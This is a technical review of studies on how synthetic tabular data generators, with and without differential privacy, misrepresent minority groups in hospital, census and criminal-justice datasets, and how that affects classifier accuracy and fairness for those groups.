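### HealthGAN and the Boston patients

The research database MIMIC-III contains the records of more than 40,000 intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, from 2001 to 2012. Bhanot and colleagues used an extract designed to repeat an earlier study of race and death within 30 days. A previous project had made a synthetic version of the extract with HealthGAN, a GAN for health records that has no equivalent of CTGAN's conditioning.

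Black patients were highly under-represented in the synthetic version, and white and Asian patients were highly over-represented. By the cut-offs above, the odds that a row described a Black patient were less than 0.8 times the odds in the real data, and the odds for white and Asian patients were more than 1.25 times the real odds. *MedEqualizer*, which uses its own extract of MIMIC-III, gives real shares of 71.2% white, 7.6% Black and 2.4% Asian. If the real data had those shares, HealthGAN's table would be more than 75.6% white, less than 6.2% Black and more than 2.9% Asian.

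HealthGAN generated too many Asian patients, even though they are a much smaller group than Black patients. Group size alone therefore can't explain which patients are missing from the synthetic records.

Black patients were highly under-represented in the synthetic data in every age band up to 80. The surplus of white patients came from men aged 81 or over. Patients of any race who died within 30 days were also highly under-represented, and death is the outcome a classifier would learn to predict from this table. Bhanot and colleagues did not train a classifier, so the effect of the missing patients on accuracy is unknown.

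They also examined two other HealthGAN tables, one of which shows that a correct share guarantees little. This table, from the American Time Use Survey, records how long people slept. The real data had 13,135 men and 17,391 women, and the synthetic data had 12,806 and 17,194. The log disparity for men was −0.01, close to an exact match. Nearly every age and sex group also had about the right share.

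To check the sleep patterns themselves, Bhanot and colleagues averaged sleep by day for each group and correlated the real averages with the synthetic ones. They then compared each group's correlation with that of everybody else. The correlation was much lower for people aged 75 and over than for the young, though part of this gap may be an artefact of the measure. Young people sleep much longer at weekends, which gives their averages a clear pattern to match, while older people sleep about the same every day. Averages that barely vary tend to correlate poorly even when the synthetic values are close to the real ones, as they were here.

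The third table covered seven kinds of diagnosis over five years in more than 280,000 children, some of them autistic. By the same kind of measure, the synthetic trends matched the real ones much less closely for Asian children in five of the seven diagnoses, including seizures and sleep disorders.

Bhanot and colleagues suggest that a conditional GAN could help by generating more records for groups that are underrepresented in the synthetic data. CTGAN is a conditional GAN, so a later comparison on the same database shows how well this works.

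### Three GANs, one hospital

*MedEqualizer* compares MedGAN, HealthGAN and CTGAN on MIMIC-III. MedGAN, the oldest of the three, first trains an autoencoder to compress patient records, then uses a GAN to generate records in compressed form. The researchers seem to have counted 80 groups, one for each combination of two sexes, five race categories, four age ranges and two outcomes. They use the same representation bands as Bhanot and colleagues but a slightly different formula, the log of the ratio of shares.

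The two formulas give similar results for small groups but diverge for large ones. If the white share rose from 71.2% to 75%, the odds formula would give +0.19 (over-represented) and the share formula +0.05 (adequate).

The three generators went wrong in different places:

- **White patients who survived** came out too few with CTGAN, close to right with HealthGAN, and right or too many with MedGAN.
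- **Black patients who died** were highly under-represented with HealthGAN, in every age band and both sexes. CTGAN made far too many Black men who died, and MedGAN too many Black women who died in two of the four age bands.
- **Asian patients who died** were too few with MedGAN if they were over 65, and too many with CTGAN at nearly all ages.

HealthGAN's shortage of Black patients who died roughly matches what Bhanot and colleagues found, which suggests that it's a habit of the generator and not just an accident of one training run. (Confusingly, the paper also describes HealthGAN as fairly proportionate for Black men who died.)

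CTGAN also generates too many records of rare kinds of patient, such as Asian patients who died, and too few of the most common kind, white survivors. The paper does not explain why, but this would be expected if the extra weight CTGAN gives rare categories in training carried over into its output. The conditional GAN therefore does not solve the problem of underrepresentation, and may move it from the minority to the majority.

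The researchers then tried adding records before training. For every combination of sex, race and age with fewer than 150 real patients, they generated records until the group had 150. CTGAN can generate records for a chosen group. For the other two generators, they trained a separate model on each small group's patients. They rejected new rows that fell outside the general range of the real data. They also trained a classifier to tell each batch of new rows from real ones, and accepted the batch only if the classifier did badly. Finally, they trained each generator again on the enlarged table.

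| Generator | Adequately represented | Highly over-represented | Highly under-represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 31 → 44 | 17 → 14 | 25 → 12 |
| HealthGAN | 25 → 47 (or 38) | 26 → 15 | 24 → 13 |
| CTGAN | 22 → 31 | 32 → 26 | 21 → 16 |

The paper gives two different figures for HealthGAN, 47 and 38. With either figure, all three generators improved on all three counts, but each still had at least 26 groups that were badly over- or underrepresented.

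It's hard to say why the method worked as well as it did. The researchers compared the new synthetic tables with the original hospital data, not with the enlarged table. The database has 38,623 patients, and if age and sex were split the same way for every race, about 61 would be Asian women aged 45 or under. Topping them up to 150 multiplies their number by about 2.4, so a perfect generator trained on the enlarged table would overproduce them by the same factor. The method can bring such a group closer to its true share only if the generator would otherwise produce too few of them.

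The same arithmetic gives about 200 Black women aged 45 or under, who would be the smallest Black group. In that case no Black group would have received extra rows. Yet in HealthGAN's data, Black patients who died went from highly under-represented to adequately represented. Perhaps the extra rows for other groups improved the training, or perhaps a second run of HealthGAN came out differently by chance. The paper does not report the repeated runs needed to tell these explanations apart.

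The researchers also did not test for significance, and chance affects these counts more than the table suggests. If a perfect generator drew a table of the original length, the synthetic count for a group of 20 real patients would vary around 20 and fall outside the "adequate" band more than half the time. Some of the 80 groups are probably that small.

The second filter could favour the rows that are worst for privacy. It checks realism with a classifier, which cannot tell real patients from copies of them, so a model that had memorised its few dozen training patients would pass easily.

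### Do missing patients get worse predictions?

Neither study of the Boston records trained a classifier. Alattal, Draghi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Probabilistic Versus Deep Generative Models*, using two other health tables. One has 10,000 people and a column for heart attacks, and the other has 1,879 people and a column for diabetes. The researchers held back 20% of each table for testing, drew 150 synthetic tables from each of five generators, and trained three kinds of classifier on each synthetic table.

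CTGAN and TVAE were among the five generators. CopulaGAN is a variant of CTGAN that handles the dependence between columns differently. DECAF is a GAN that generates each column from the columns that cause it. It can also remove the link between ethnicity and the outcome, but Alattal and colleagues kept that link because ethnicity matters for diagnosis.

The fifth, BayesBoost, fits a Bayesian network rather than a neural network. PrivBayes also uses a Bayesian network, but BayesBoost adds no privacy noise. *Identifying and handling data bias within primary healthcare data using synthetic data* describes how BayesBoost looks for people whom the data serve badly before it fits the network. The method sets aside a validation sample stratified by a protected attribute such as ethnicity, trains a classifier on the remaining records, and checks how well the classifier predicts the disease in the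 sample. It then generates extra cases like those that are hard for the classifier to predict.

These are the results for random forests, the classifier that did best on the real data:

| Training table | Heart attack: accuracy | Heart attack: AUROC | Diabetes: accuracy | Diabetes: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.951 |
| BayesBoost | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.882 | 0.947 |
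| TVAE | 0.904 | 0.869 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| CTGAN | 0.889 | 0.854 | 0.545 | 0.500 |
| CopulaGAN | 0.887 | 0.853 | 0.542 | 0.503 |
| DECAF | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.601 | 0.512 |

On the diabetes table, classifiers could learn nothing useful from the data that any of the three GANs produced. Alattal and colleagues left every generator at its default settings, which puts GANs at a disadvantage. The table's small size does not fully explain the result, because CTGAN did far better in the Mexican experiment with a similar number of training rows.

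There are reasons to discount BayesBoost's lead somewhat. Draghi and two of the other researchers had developed BayesBoost. The heart-attack records used as real data also came from a synthetic dataset, published by the Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a UK database of primary care records. Two members of the team had earlier worked on generating synthetic UK primary care data. If a Bayesian network generated the CPRD dataset, BayesBoost only had to recover the kind of structure it uses itself. The diabetes results are safer evidence. BayesBoost also came first there with random forests, but with logistic regression it tied with TVAE on AUROC (0.854).

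Some generators left out whole ethnic groups. In one randomly chosen table per generator, DECAF produced nobody from the "other" or "unknown" groups in the heart-attack data, and nobody from "other" in the diabetes data. TVAE produced no people of mixed ethnicity in the heart-attack data and no Asian people in the diabetes data. It also seems to have produced no white people in the heart-attack data, where they are the largest group. CTGAN and CopulaGAN kept the ethnic shares close to the real ones. BayesBoost deliberately raised the shares of some minorities to nearly double. A rise from 3% to 6%, for example, would be a log disparity of +0.72, so BayesBoost is highly unrepresentative by Bhanot and colleagues' standard. That's fine for training a model, but anyone who used the table to estimate how many Asian patients a clinic has would get a badly wrong answer.

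On the diabetes table, CTGAN produced the right number of Asian patients, while TVAE produced none, at least in the synthetic table that the researchers inspected. But predictions for Asian patients were probably more accurate with TVAE's data. For each ethnic group, Alattal and colleagues report only the ratio of its accuracy to that of Asian patients, whom they singled out as under-represented, but these ratios and the overall scores together give rough limits. Logistic regression trained on CTGAN's data had an overall accuracy of 0.544 and ratios mostly between 0.96 and 1.04, so its accuracy for Asian patients was probably no higher than 0.57. With TVAE's data, its overall accuracy was 0.767 and the highest reported ratio was 1.17, so its accuracy for Asian patients was probably at least 0.66.

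CTGAN is the fairer generator by these ratios alone because its classifier is almost equally inaccurate for every group, which is another case of levelling down. The model trained on real data had an accuracy of 0.831 and ratios close to 1, so accuracy for Asian patients fell by about 0.25 or more with CTGAN and by clearly less with TVAE.

A classifier can do reasonably well for people missing from its training data. If diabetes depends on blood sugar, weight and age in much the same way for everyone, a model trained on other groups also works for Asian patients. Leaving a group out does the most damage when its members differ from everyone else in ways that matter for the prediction. A generator that includes them but produces inaccurate blood sugar values for them can easily be worse than one that omits them.

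Accuracy also hides errors that matter to patients. Alattal and colleagues looked at equalised odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. On the heart-attack data, the naive Bayes classifier trained on real data was within 5% of parity for every ethnic group. With training on BayesBoost's tables, the equalised-odds ratio for Black relative to Asian patients was 1.71, and the ratios for the "other" group fell to between 0.46 and 0.60, depending on the classifier. GAN tables also caused large shifts. TVAE kept the ratios closest to those of the models trained on real data, even though its tables left out some groups.

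These ratios probably depend on very few people. The real-trained random forest's accuracy, recall and precision imply that about 13% of the people in the heart-attack data had one, so a test set of 2,000 has about 270 cases. If Asian people made up 5% of those cases, there would be 13 of them, and one more correct prediction would raise their true positive rate by almost eight percentage points. Every ratio uses the Asian group as its reference, so an error in that group's rate affects all the ratios.

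### Diffusion models

None of these hospital studies tested a diffusion model, though Alattal and colleagues list doing so as future work. This is a serious gap because diffusion models are now among the strongest generators of tables. TabDDPM adds and removes bell-curve noise in numerical columns and random switches between categories in categorical ones. TabSyn first compresses each row with a variational autoencoder, then runs diffusion on the compressed version.

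The general evidence is encouraging but inconclusive for small groups, since Bi and colleagues call better coverage of minority modes a tendency, not a guarantee. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) reports that TabSyn's error in the distribution of each column is below 1%. If that means that fewer than 1% of the rows are in the wrong category, a category with 0.5% of the patients could disappear completely and the error would still be below 1%.

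*FairDiffuseVQVAE* also points out that these models inherit any bias in their training data. Researchers have responded with versions such as FairTabDDPM, which adds a fairness penalty to training so that the generator departs from the real data where those data are biased. Missing patients are a different problem, because a generator that drops Black patients departs from the real data by mistake. *Diffusion and Flow Matching Models for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, asks researchers to report how useful a table is for minority groups alongside its fidelity and privacy, and warns that versions with differential privacy may cover minority groups less well as a result.

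TabSyn is worth checking because its first stage is a variational autoencoder. TVAE, also a variational autoencoder, was the generator that lost categories in the patching experiment and whole ethnic groups in the heart-attack and diabetes data. If TabSyn's autoencoder merges a rare group with its neighbours, the diffusion stage cannot separate them again. This is a conjecture, since TabSyn's autoencoder has a different design from TVAE's. Someone with access to MIMIC-III could easily test it by training TabSyn, TabDDPM and CTGAN several times each and computing the log disparity of the same 80 groups for every run.

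## Privacy noise, group sizes and accuracy: the Adult and Texas experiments

The hospital generators lost patients even without privacy noise. Differential privacy adds noise, and noise of a fixed size distorts small counts more than large ones. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2022) found that PATE-GAN shrinks small groups or drops them, while PrivBayes makes them larger. With both generators, classifiers trained on the synthetic tables tended to lose more accuracy for the small group than for the large one. The title likens PrivBayes to Robin Hood, who took from the rich, and PATE-GAN to a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which people who already have much receive more.

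### Three generators, a hundred tables each

The main results come from two datasets. Adult has 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Texas has records of 49,983 hospital discharges from 2013, and the task is to predict whether the patient stayed a week or longer.

The three generators add noise in different places. PrivBayes adds it to counts. DP-WGAN is a GAN that adds it during training, using DP-SGD. At each step, DP-SGD caps how much any one record can contribute to the update of the discriminator's weights, then adds random noise to the sum of the contributions. PATE-GAN has several discriminators that vote on whether a row is real, and adds noise to the votes.

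For every setting, Ganev and colleagues trained ten generators and drew ten tables from each, all with as many rows as the real table. They trained a logistic regression on each of the 100 tables and scored it on real test records. For comparison, they trained one logistic regression on the real records without differential privacy and 100 on the real records with it. Those 100 give an idea of how much performance is lost to privacy when no synthetic data is involved. The researchers set ε to 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and infinity (no noise).

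Ganev and colleagues first used one sex as the minority group. They removed records until that sex made up 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50% of the table and exactly half of each sex had the outcome, in both the training and test data. Guessing is therefore 50% accurate for both sexes. This avoids a weakness of the Mexican experiment, where differences in how common the outcome was could distort accuracy.

The balancing also has drawbacks. It removes any real link between sex and income, which a generator would otherwise have to reproduce, and it removes many records. About 24% of the people in Adult have a high income, so a balanced training table has at most about 15,600 rows, and a 1% minority in it has at most 156 people.

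### How PrivBayes invents people

PrivBayes makes a table in four steps:

1. For each column, choose a few "parent" columns that help to predict it. As *Synthetic Tabular Data* explains, it makes these choices greedily, and it scores candidates with a substitute for mutual information (how much one column reveals about another) because the exact measure would need a lot of noise.
2. Count the records in every combination of a column and its parents, and add Laplace noise to every count, including the zeros.
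3. Set negative counts to zero and rescale the rest into probabilities.
4. Draw each new row column by column from those probabilities.

The extra people come from step 3. Some repair is necessary because it is impossible to sample from a negative probability. *Synthetic Data Generation with Differential Privacy via Bayesian Networks* (Bao, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which the noisy share of children aged 5 to 9 is −0.1, and replaces it with zero.

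Laplace noise of scale *b* is positive half the time, and when it is positive it averages *b*. In an empty cell, clipping turns all the negative noise into zero and keeps all the positive noise, so the cell gains *b*/2 people on average. For a cell with *c* real people, the expected count after clipping is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\,c+\text{noise})]=c+\frac{b}{2}\,e^{-c/b}.$$

With *b* = 10, an empty cell gains 5 people on average, a cell of 10 gains 1.8, and a cell of 50 gains only 0.03. Clipping therefore adds people almost entirely to cells that have few or none.

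Small groups leave more cells empty in a table of counts. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people belong to a minority, and the generator counts everyone by group and by 500 combinations of other attributes. The minority can fill at most 100 of its 500 cells. Suppose it fills 50, while the majority's 9,900 members fill 400 of theirs. If the generator counts ten such tables and splits ε = 1 evenly among them, it adds noise of scale 10 to every count.

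| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 100 | 9,900 |
| Empty cells | 450 | 100 |
| Invented people (5 per empty cell) | 2,250 | 500 |
| Total after clipping | 2,350 | 10,400 |
| Share before | 1% | 99% |
| Share after | 18% | 82% |

After rescaling, a synthetic table of 10,000 rows would have about 1,840 minority members instead of 100. About 96% of them would have a combination of attributes that no real member of the group has. These invented records make the synthetic group both far too large and a very poor match for the real one.

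The table counts only the gains in empty cells. If the real people are spread evenly over the occupied cells, including the gains in those cells raises the minority's share from 18% to 19%. The same formula gives a share of 3% for a privacy budget ten times larger (noise of scale 1) and 45% for one ten times smaller (scale 100). As the noise grows, the share approaches 50%, because each group has half of the cells.

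Ganev and colleagues observed the same pattern. As they lowered ε, PrivBayes balanced the sexes more evenly, with the largest shifts in the most unequal tables. They attribute this to the clipping of negative counts. Their tables may well have been emptier than the invented table, because they sorted numerical columns into 50 bins and used a network of degree three, which allows each column up to three parents. For example, a table of two numerical columns, sex and a yes-or-no column has 10,000 cells, 5,000 for each sex. A minority of 156 people would leave at least 4,844 of its cells empty.

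How much a group's share changes depends on which noisy table the generator draws the group from. If PrivBayes counted the sexes on their own, noise of scale 10 would typically turn a count of 100 people into something like 90 or 110. Andrey and colleagues use this in a generator that counts group sizes directly, which preserves group shares even when it uses only a small part of the privacy budget on those counts. But a correct share would not remove the invented combinations within the group.

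### No clean way to round up

Clipping negative counts to zero is crude, but a better repair can't remove the bias. *Observations on the Bias of Nonnegative Mechanisms for Differential Privacy* (2021) proves that no rounding rule can keep counts with Laplace noise non-negative and also make them right on average for every true count. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) attributes the bias to the requirement that counts can't be negative, not to other adjustments such as making them add up to a fixed total.

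The US census has the same problem. *Integer Subspace Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that when the Census Bureau's method holds a state's total fixed, small counties tend to come out too large and large counties too small. The paper's own method avoided this for counties. It never produced a negative county count in 1,000 simulated runs, so no counts needed clipping. This result may not carry over to a generator that splits people by four attributes at once, because counties have many residents and most of the generator's cells have very few.

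Another option is to delete small noisy counts. *SafeTab-P* (2025) describes how the 2020 census did this in a file on detailed population groups to keep groups with no members out of the published figures. This also removes some real groups, and the counts for the small groups that remain are too high on average. In *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025), a preprocessing step merges all categories with frequencies below a threshold into one. This limits the number of empty cells, but the rare categories can no longer be told apart.

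### How PATE-GAN loses people

PATE-GAN hides the real records behind a committee, as Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, explain:

1. Split the real records into separate parts and train one discriminator, a "teacher", on each.
2. Have the generator make rows, and have each teacher vote on whether a row is real or fake.
3. Add Laplace noise to the two vote totals and label the row with the winner.
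4. Train a "student" discriminator on the generated rows and their noisy labels, and train the generator to fool the student.

The student never sees a real record. All that the generator learns about real people reaches it through the labels.

The published design has one teacher per 1,000 records. A group that makes up 1% of the table therefore has about ten members per teacher, and more than half of a teacher's batches of 64 records contain none of them. Many teachers will probably vote "fake" on a minority row because they have trained on few like it. If nine of 15 teachers vote "fake", the student receives only the label "fake", and the six "real" votes have no effect. The student learns to label minority rows as fake, and the generator stops making them. Noise adds to the problem when the vote is close. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023), which analyses the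 same voting scheme in classifiers, links its unfairness partly to how confident the teachers' votes are.

On Adult, PATE-GAN barely generated the minority sex when it made up 5% or 1% of the real records. On Texas, the same happened at 10%, 5% and 1%. These results held at every ε except 0.01, where the noise probably swamped the votes and the generator learned too little to leave any group out consistently.

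PATE-GAN lost these groups even at infinite ε, which means no noise, so privacy noise does not fully explain the loss of the smallest groups, despite the title's "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact". In the study's dataset of handwritten digits, Ganev and colleagues cut the number of eights to a tenth of the largest class, and PATE-GAN then produced no eights, with or without noise. They suspect that the teachers passed none on to the student as real. In a table of 152,369 shoppers with 20 purchasing styles, PATE-GAN also moved people from the small classes to the large ones, even without noise. Noise did matter when the imbalance was milder. About 24% of people in Adult have a high income, and PATE-GAN made that class smaller as ε fell.

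Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro examined six public versions of PATE-GAN and found that two, including the inventors' first release from 2019, have no teachers, just one discriminator that sees all the data. The 2022 experiments used each generator's default settings, but the paper does not name the release of PATE-GAN. If it was the 2019 one, the teachers can't be the reason for the missing people, and the likely cause would be the mode dropping that affects other GANs.

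DP-WGAN did not shift group sizes in a consistent direction. It kept the sexes in roughly the right proportion when ε was above 0.1, but at 0.1 and below the group sizes looked random. *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* (2023) explains that neural generators use some of their privacy budget at each training step, whereas generators like PrivBayes divide theirs among the columns. With a small budget, DP-WGAN has to stop after a few steps, before it has learned much.

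### A larger share does not protect the minority

All three generators harmed the minority sex more than the majority. On Texas, the minority's extra loss grew as ε fell for every generator, whether it had enlarged the group or nearly deleted it. The conference poster states without qualification that groups underrepresented in the real data lose disproportionately, whatever their size in the synthetic data. The paper makes a more careful claim, that the drops are bigger "and/or more variable". Greater variability is a weaker finding, but it still matters to someone who receives a single table, because that person gets one of the 100 results and can't know whether it is a good one.

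The private classifiers trained directly on real records give the clearest picture of how group size matters. For Adult, Ganev and colleagues report the privacy level at which women start to lose more accuracy than men:

| Women's share of the records | Women lose more than men when ε is |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 or less |
| 25% or 10% | 1 or less |
| 5% | 10 or less |
| 1% | 100 or less |

Women lose more accuracy than men even in the 50% row, where they are not a minority. This is probably because the classifier trained on real data without privacy was more accurate for women than for men at every share of women in the data. With enough noise, accuracy falls to about 50% for both sexes, so women have more accuracy to lose. For example, if accuracy starts at 84% for women and 78% for men and both drop to 50%, women lose 34 points and men lose 28, even though the noise is applied to both in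 the same way.

This could also account for some of the loss in the other rows, but it would not easily explain why the threshold rises a thousandfold as the women's share falls from 50% to 1%. Group size very probably has a separate effect. Classifiers trained on PrivBayes tables followed the private classifiers most closely.

Enlarging the minority group doesn't help because the noise distorts the relations between attributes within it. Suppose the group has 40 graduates, 24 of whom have a high income. If the noise adds 10 to the high earners and takes 10 from the others, the counts become 34 and 6, and the share with a high income rises from 60% to 85%. The same noise applied to 4,000 majority graduates raises their share from 60% to only 60.25%. PrivBayes draws the extra minority rows from the distorted shares.

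Logistic regression is a limited test of this kind of damage. Unless someone adds a column combining sex and degree, it gives a degree the same weight for men and women, so it can't learn a relation that holds only for the minority, even from real records. A more flexible classifier could learn that relation from the real table, so its accuracy could fall more when it is trained on the synthetic one.

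When ε was below 10, classifiers trained on PATE-GAN's tables were more accurate than the private classifiers for both sexes, although the tables had few members of the minority. Ganev and colleagues call this perhaps surprising. As with the Asian patients missing from TVAE's diabetes table, a classifier can learn about women from men if the other columns predict the outcome in much the same way for both. The experiment's design makes this easier, because sex is unrelated to the outcome after the balancing.

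*Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* linked smaller minority shares to less fair predictions. It based the share on minority members with a particular outcome, and judged fairness by equalised odds, a gap between groups. Ganev and colleagues instead fixed the proportion with the outcome at half for each sex and measured each group's own loss. The minority share can affect the gap between groups without reliably indicating how accurate the predictions are for the minority.

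### Rare outcomes and false links

Ganev and colleagues also treated the rarer outcome as the minority, without balancing the data first. This was the 24% of people with a high income in Adult and the 19.5% with a long stay in Texas. They measured precision, the fraction of people predicted to have an outcome who do have it. As ε fell, precision dropped more for the rarer outcome in both datasets, again whether the synthetic tables had too many or too few people with that outcome.

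Recall, the fraction of people with the outcome whom the classifier finds, changed less regularly. For the rarer outcome, it often fell at first as ε decreased, then rose again when ε was below 0.1. Ganev and colleagues think the tables had become more random by then. A classifier that assigns the rare label more often finds more of the people who have the outcome but also mislabels many others, so the rise in recall does not show that the tables had improved.

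The loss of accuracy can also spread beyond the small group. When PATE-GAN trained on digits with few eights, classifiers also got much worse at recognizing twos, fives and nines, which look a bit like eights. Ganev and colleagues speculate that members of a majority who resemble a minority may suffer too, but they did not test this on the tables about people.

Private generators can also create a relation between a group and an outcome. Ganev and colleagues measured this with mutual information,

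$$I(G;Y)=\sum_{g,y}p(g,y)\,\ln\frac{p(g,y)}{p(g)\,p(y)},$$

where *G* is the group and *Y* the outcome. It is zero when knowing a person's group tells nothing about the outcome, and because of the balancing it should be zero for sex. DP-WGAN's tables came closest, and PrivBayes was nearly as good except for a few noisy cases at ε of 0.1 and below. PATE-GAN's tables contained a clear link between sex and the outcome at those levels, in both Adult and Texas. An analyst who used such a table to study income differences between men and women would find one that the generator had made up.

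### Groups defined by age, sex and race

In the last experiment, a group is a combination of age, sex and race. Ganev and colleagues set the minority sex at 5% or 25% of the records and ε at 0.1, 10 or infinity. At 5%, there were 16 groups in Adult and 21 in Texas. At 25%, there were 19 in Adult and 27 in Texas.

PrivBayes again narrowed the differences in size between groups, and PATE-GAN widened them. This time DP-WGAN behaved more like PrivBayes, and on Adult it did not preserve the group sizes even without noise.

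Ganev and colleagues found that nearly every group lost accuracy compared with the classifier trained on real data. They describe this as "everybody gets poorer", in contrast to an earlier study of private image classifiers, which found that the poor get poorer while the rich get richer. The losses were clearly worse at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 10, and smaller with PATE-GAN and PrivBayes than with DP-WGAN. The researchers consider the overall loss unsurprising, because a synthetic table should not be more useful than the data it comes from. The ensemble in the Mexican experiment did outperform training on the real records, but every comparison here is between single classifiers.

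The few groups that gained accuracy were all small, and their accuracy varied much more from run to run than that of the larger groups. Chance is the best explanation for most of these gains.

Ganev and colleagues discarded groups with fewer than 25 members. This was reasonable because results for such small groups would have been mostly noise, but it excludes the people who could be harmed most. Adult has two sexes and five race categories, so even two age bands would give 20 combinations. When the minority sex made up 5% of the records, 16 of these groups remained, three fewer than at 25%. Texas lost six groups between the same two settings. The harshest setting therefore leaves out more of the smallest groups, which could make its effects look milder than they are. The Mexican experiment could have included groups of ten people, which this cutoff would have excluded.

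Age and race had a real relation to the outcome here, because the researchers had balanced only sex. PrivBayes weakened the relation between group and outcome as the privacy got stronger. PATE-GAN weakened it at ε = 10 but made it stronger at ε = 0.1 than it was with no noise. On Texas, PATE-GAN exaggerated it at every privacy level. Synthetic versions of the same hospital records could make age, sex and race seem to matter less or more for the length of a stay than they really do, depending on which generator the publisher chose.

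### Is ε what the label says?

All these results depend on the code adding as much noise as ε requires, and it often doesn't. Before running their experiments, Ganev and colleagues found and fixed a bug in the open-source PrivBayes package that broke its privacy guarantee. *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024) audited versions of PrivBayes, MST and DP-WGAN and found several more bugs. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) found two in the version of PrivBayes included in Synthcity, a popular library, one of which can set the noise to zero.

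PATE-GAN's record is worse. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro examined six versions and found 19 privacy violations. All six leaked more about individuals than their stated ε allows, and none reproduced the accuracy in the original paper. At ε = 1, the amount by which their AUROCs exceeded the 0.5 of a random guess was on average 25% to 77% smaller than in that paper. If the code behind the 2022 results also added too little noise, a correct version would have produced worse tables at the same ε, and perhaps larger losses for small groups.

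Stronger private generators than these three now exist. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) builds its experiments on AIM, which recent tutorials at two database and data-mining conferences called the state of the art. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026) updates PATE-GAN by keeping the voting teachers and giving the student a newer kind of neural network. It has the highest mean AUROC on Adult among the methods compared, but that score would hardly change if the generator left out 1% of the population.

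## Can the loss be avoided or corrected? Private synthetic data on Adult and COMPAS

Training on synthetic data from PrivBayes, DP-WGAN and PATE-GAN tended to reduce accuracy more for the minority than for the majority. A publisher who needs differential privacy could use a better generator, or keep the same one and correct the classifier. Researchers have tested both options, mostly on Adult and on COMPAS, a file of 7,214 US criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica released. The COMPAS task is to predict who reoffended, and the groups are Black and white defendants.

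### Fairer on synthetic people than on real ones

Van Breugel and colleagues found that a classifier's score on synthetic rows can be too high or too low. Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, examined whether fairness measured on synthetic rows is also inaccurate. They generated synthetic tables with PrivBayes and two GAN-based generators at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, and tested each classifier on both synthetic and real rows. They measured fairness by two gaps between groups. The positive-rate gap is the difference in how often the classifier predicts the outcome, and the true-positive gap is the difference in the proportion of people with the outcome whom the classifier correctly identifies.

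The classifiers tended to be less fair when tested on real people than on synthetic data. The exceptions came from Adult at ε = 0.1. Pereira and colleagues report the direction of these differences but not their size.

Testing on synthetic rows understated overall performance in some cases and overstated it in others. For logistic regression on PrivBayes versions of Adult, the AUROC was 0.19 higher on real rows than on synthetic ones at ε = 0.1, and 0.05 higher at ε = 10. With one of the GAN-based generators on COMPAS, the AUROC was 0.47 lower on real rows at ε = 0.1, and 0.32 lower at ε = 10.

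The tests on real rows also give a reason to distrust the positive-rate gap, which can shrink while the classifier misses more high-earning women. The gap between men and women was 16 points for the classifier trained on real Adult records, 14 with PrivBayes at ε = 10 and 11 at ε = 0.1. The classifier found 41% of high-earning women when trained on real records, 43% at ε = 10 and only 12% at ε = 0.1. Pereira and colleagues conclude that more privacy does not necessarily mean more bias, which is true when bias is measured by the positive-rate gap.

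### Generators that come close to the real data

*Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2024) compared eight private generators on the same datasets. AIM came first and MWEM PGM second on almost every measure. MWEM PGM repeatedly looks for a marginal that its current model gets wrong, measures it with noise and updates the model. AIM refines this method.

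The researchers split the real records at random ten times, trained logistic regressions on synthetic versions of 80% of them and tested on the remaining 20%. The table gives their accuracies for Adult at ε = 5. The last two columns follow from those accuracies. If a fraction *p* of a group has a high income and the classifier predicts a high income for a fraction *q*, then

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy}+p+q-1}{2p}.$$

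The results match the true-positive gaps that the researchers report to within half a percentage point.

| Training table | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | High-earning women found | High-earning men found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 92.4% | 80.4% | 40% | 58% |
| AIM | 91.9% | 79.4% | 35% | 56% |
| MWEM PGM | 90.9% | 77.9% | 28% | 48% |
| MST | 91.4% | 75.6% | 25% | 29% |
| PrivBayes | 89.2% | 70.9% | 2% | 12% |
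| PATE-GAN | 89.2% | 69.5% | 0% | 0% |

MWEM PGM gives a favourable result, with accuracy only 1.5 points lower for women and 2.5 points lower for men than that of the model trained on real data.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because 89% of the women in Adult have a low income. A classifier that predicts "low" for every woman is right 89% of the time, and PATE-GAN's classifier does almost exactly that. The real-trained model is only about three points more accurate for women than always predicting "low", and MWEM PGM loses half of that gain. For men, the corresponding gain is 11 points, and MWEM PGM loses less than a quarter of it. MWEM PGM also reduces the true positive rate for women from 40% to 28%, a drop of almost a third, while the rate for men drops by about a sixth.

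AIM came much closer to avoiding the loss. The true positive rate fell by about five points for women and about two for men, so a small extra loss for women remains. PrivBayes did far worse. Its table gave a high income to 26% of women instead of 11%, perhaps because negative counts were clipped, yet the classifier trained on it found almost none of the real high-earning women.

The conditions were also mild, because women make up a third of Adult (16,192 of 48,842 people) and ε = 5 is fairly weak privacy. Ganev and colleagues had found that when women were 25% of the records, they lost more than men only at ε of 1 or less. Pereira and colleagues found that on Adult, AIM's true positive rates were comparable to those from real data only above ε = 1.

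On COMPAS, models trained on data from AIM and MWEM PGM came within 0.2 points of the accuracy of models trained on real data for each group. But the models used only charge severity, number of prior crimes and age category as predictors. With race and the outcome, the data had five columns, few enough for a good generator to capture nearly every relation among them. Black defendants are also the larger group in this file, so the experiment provides little evidence about small minority groups.

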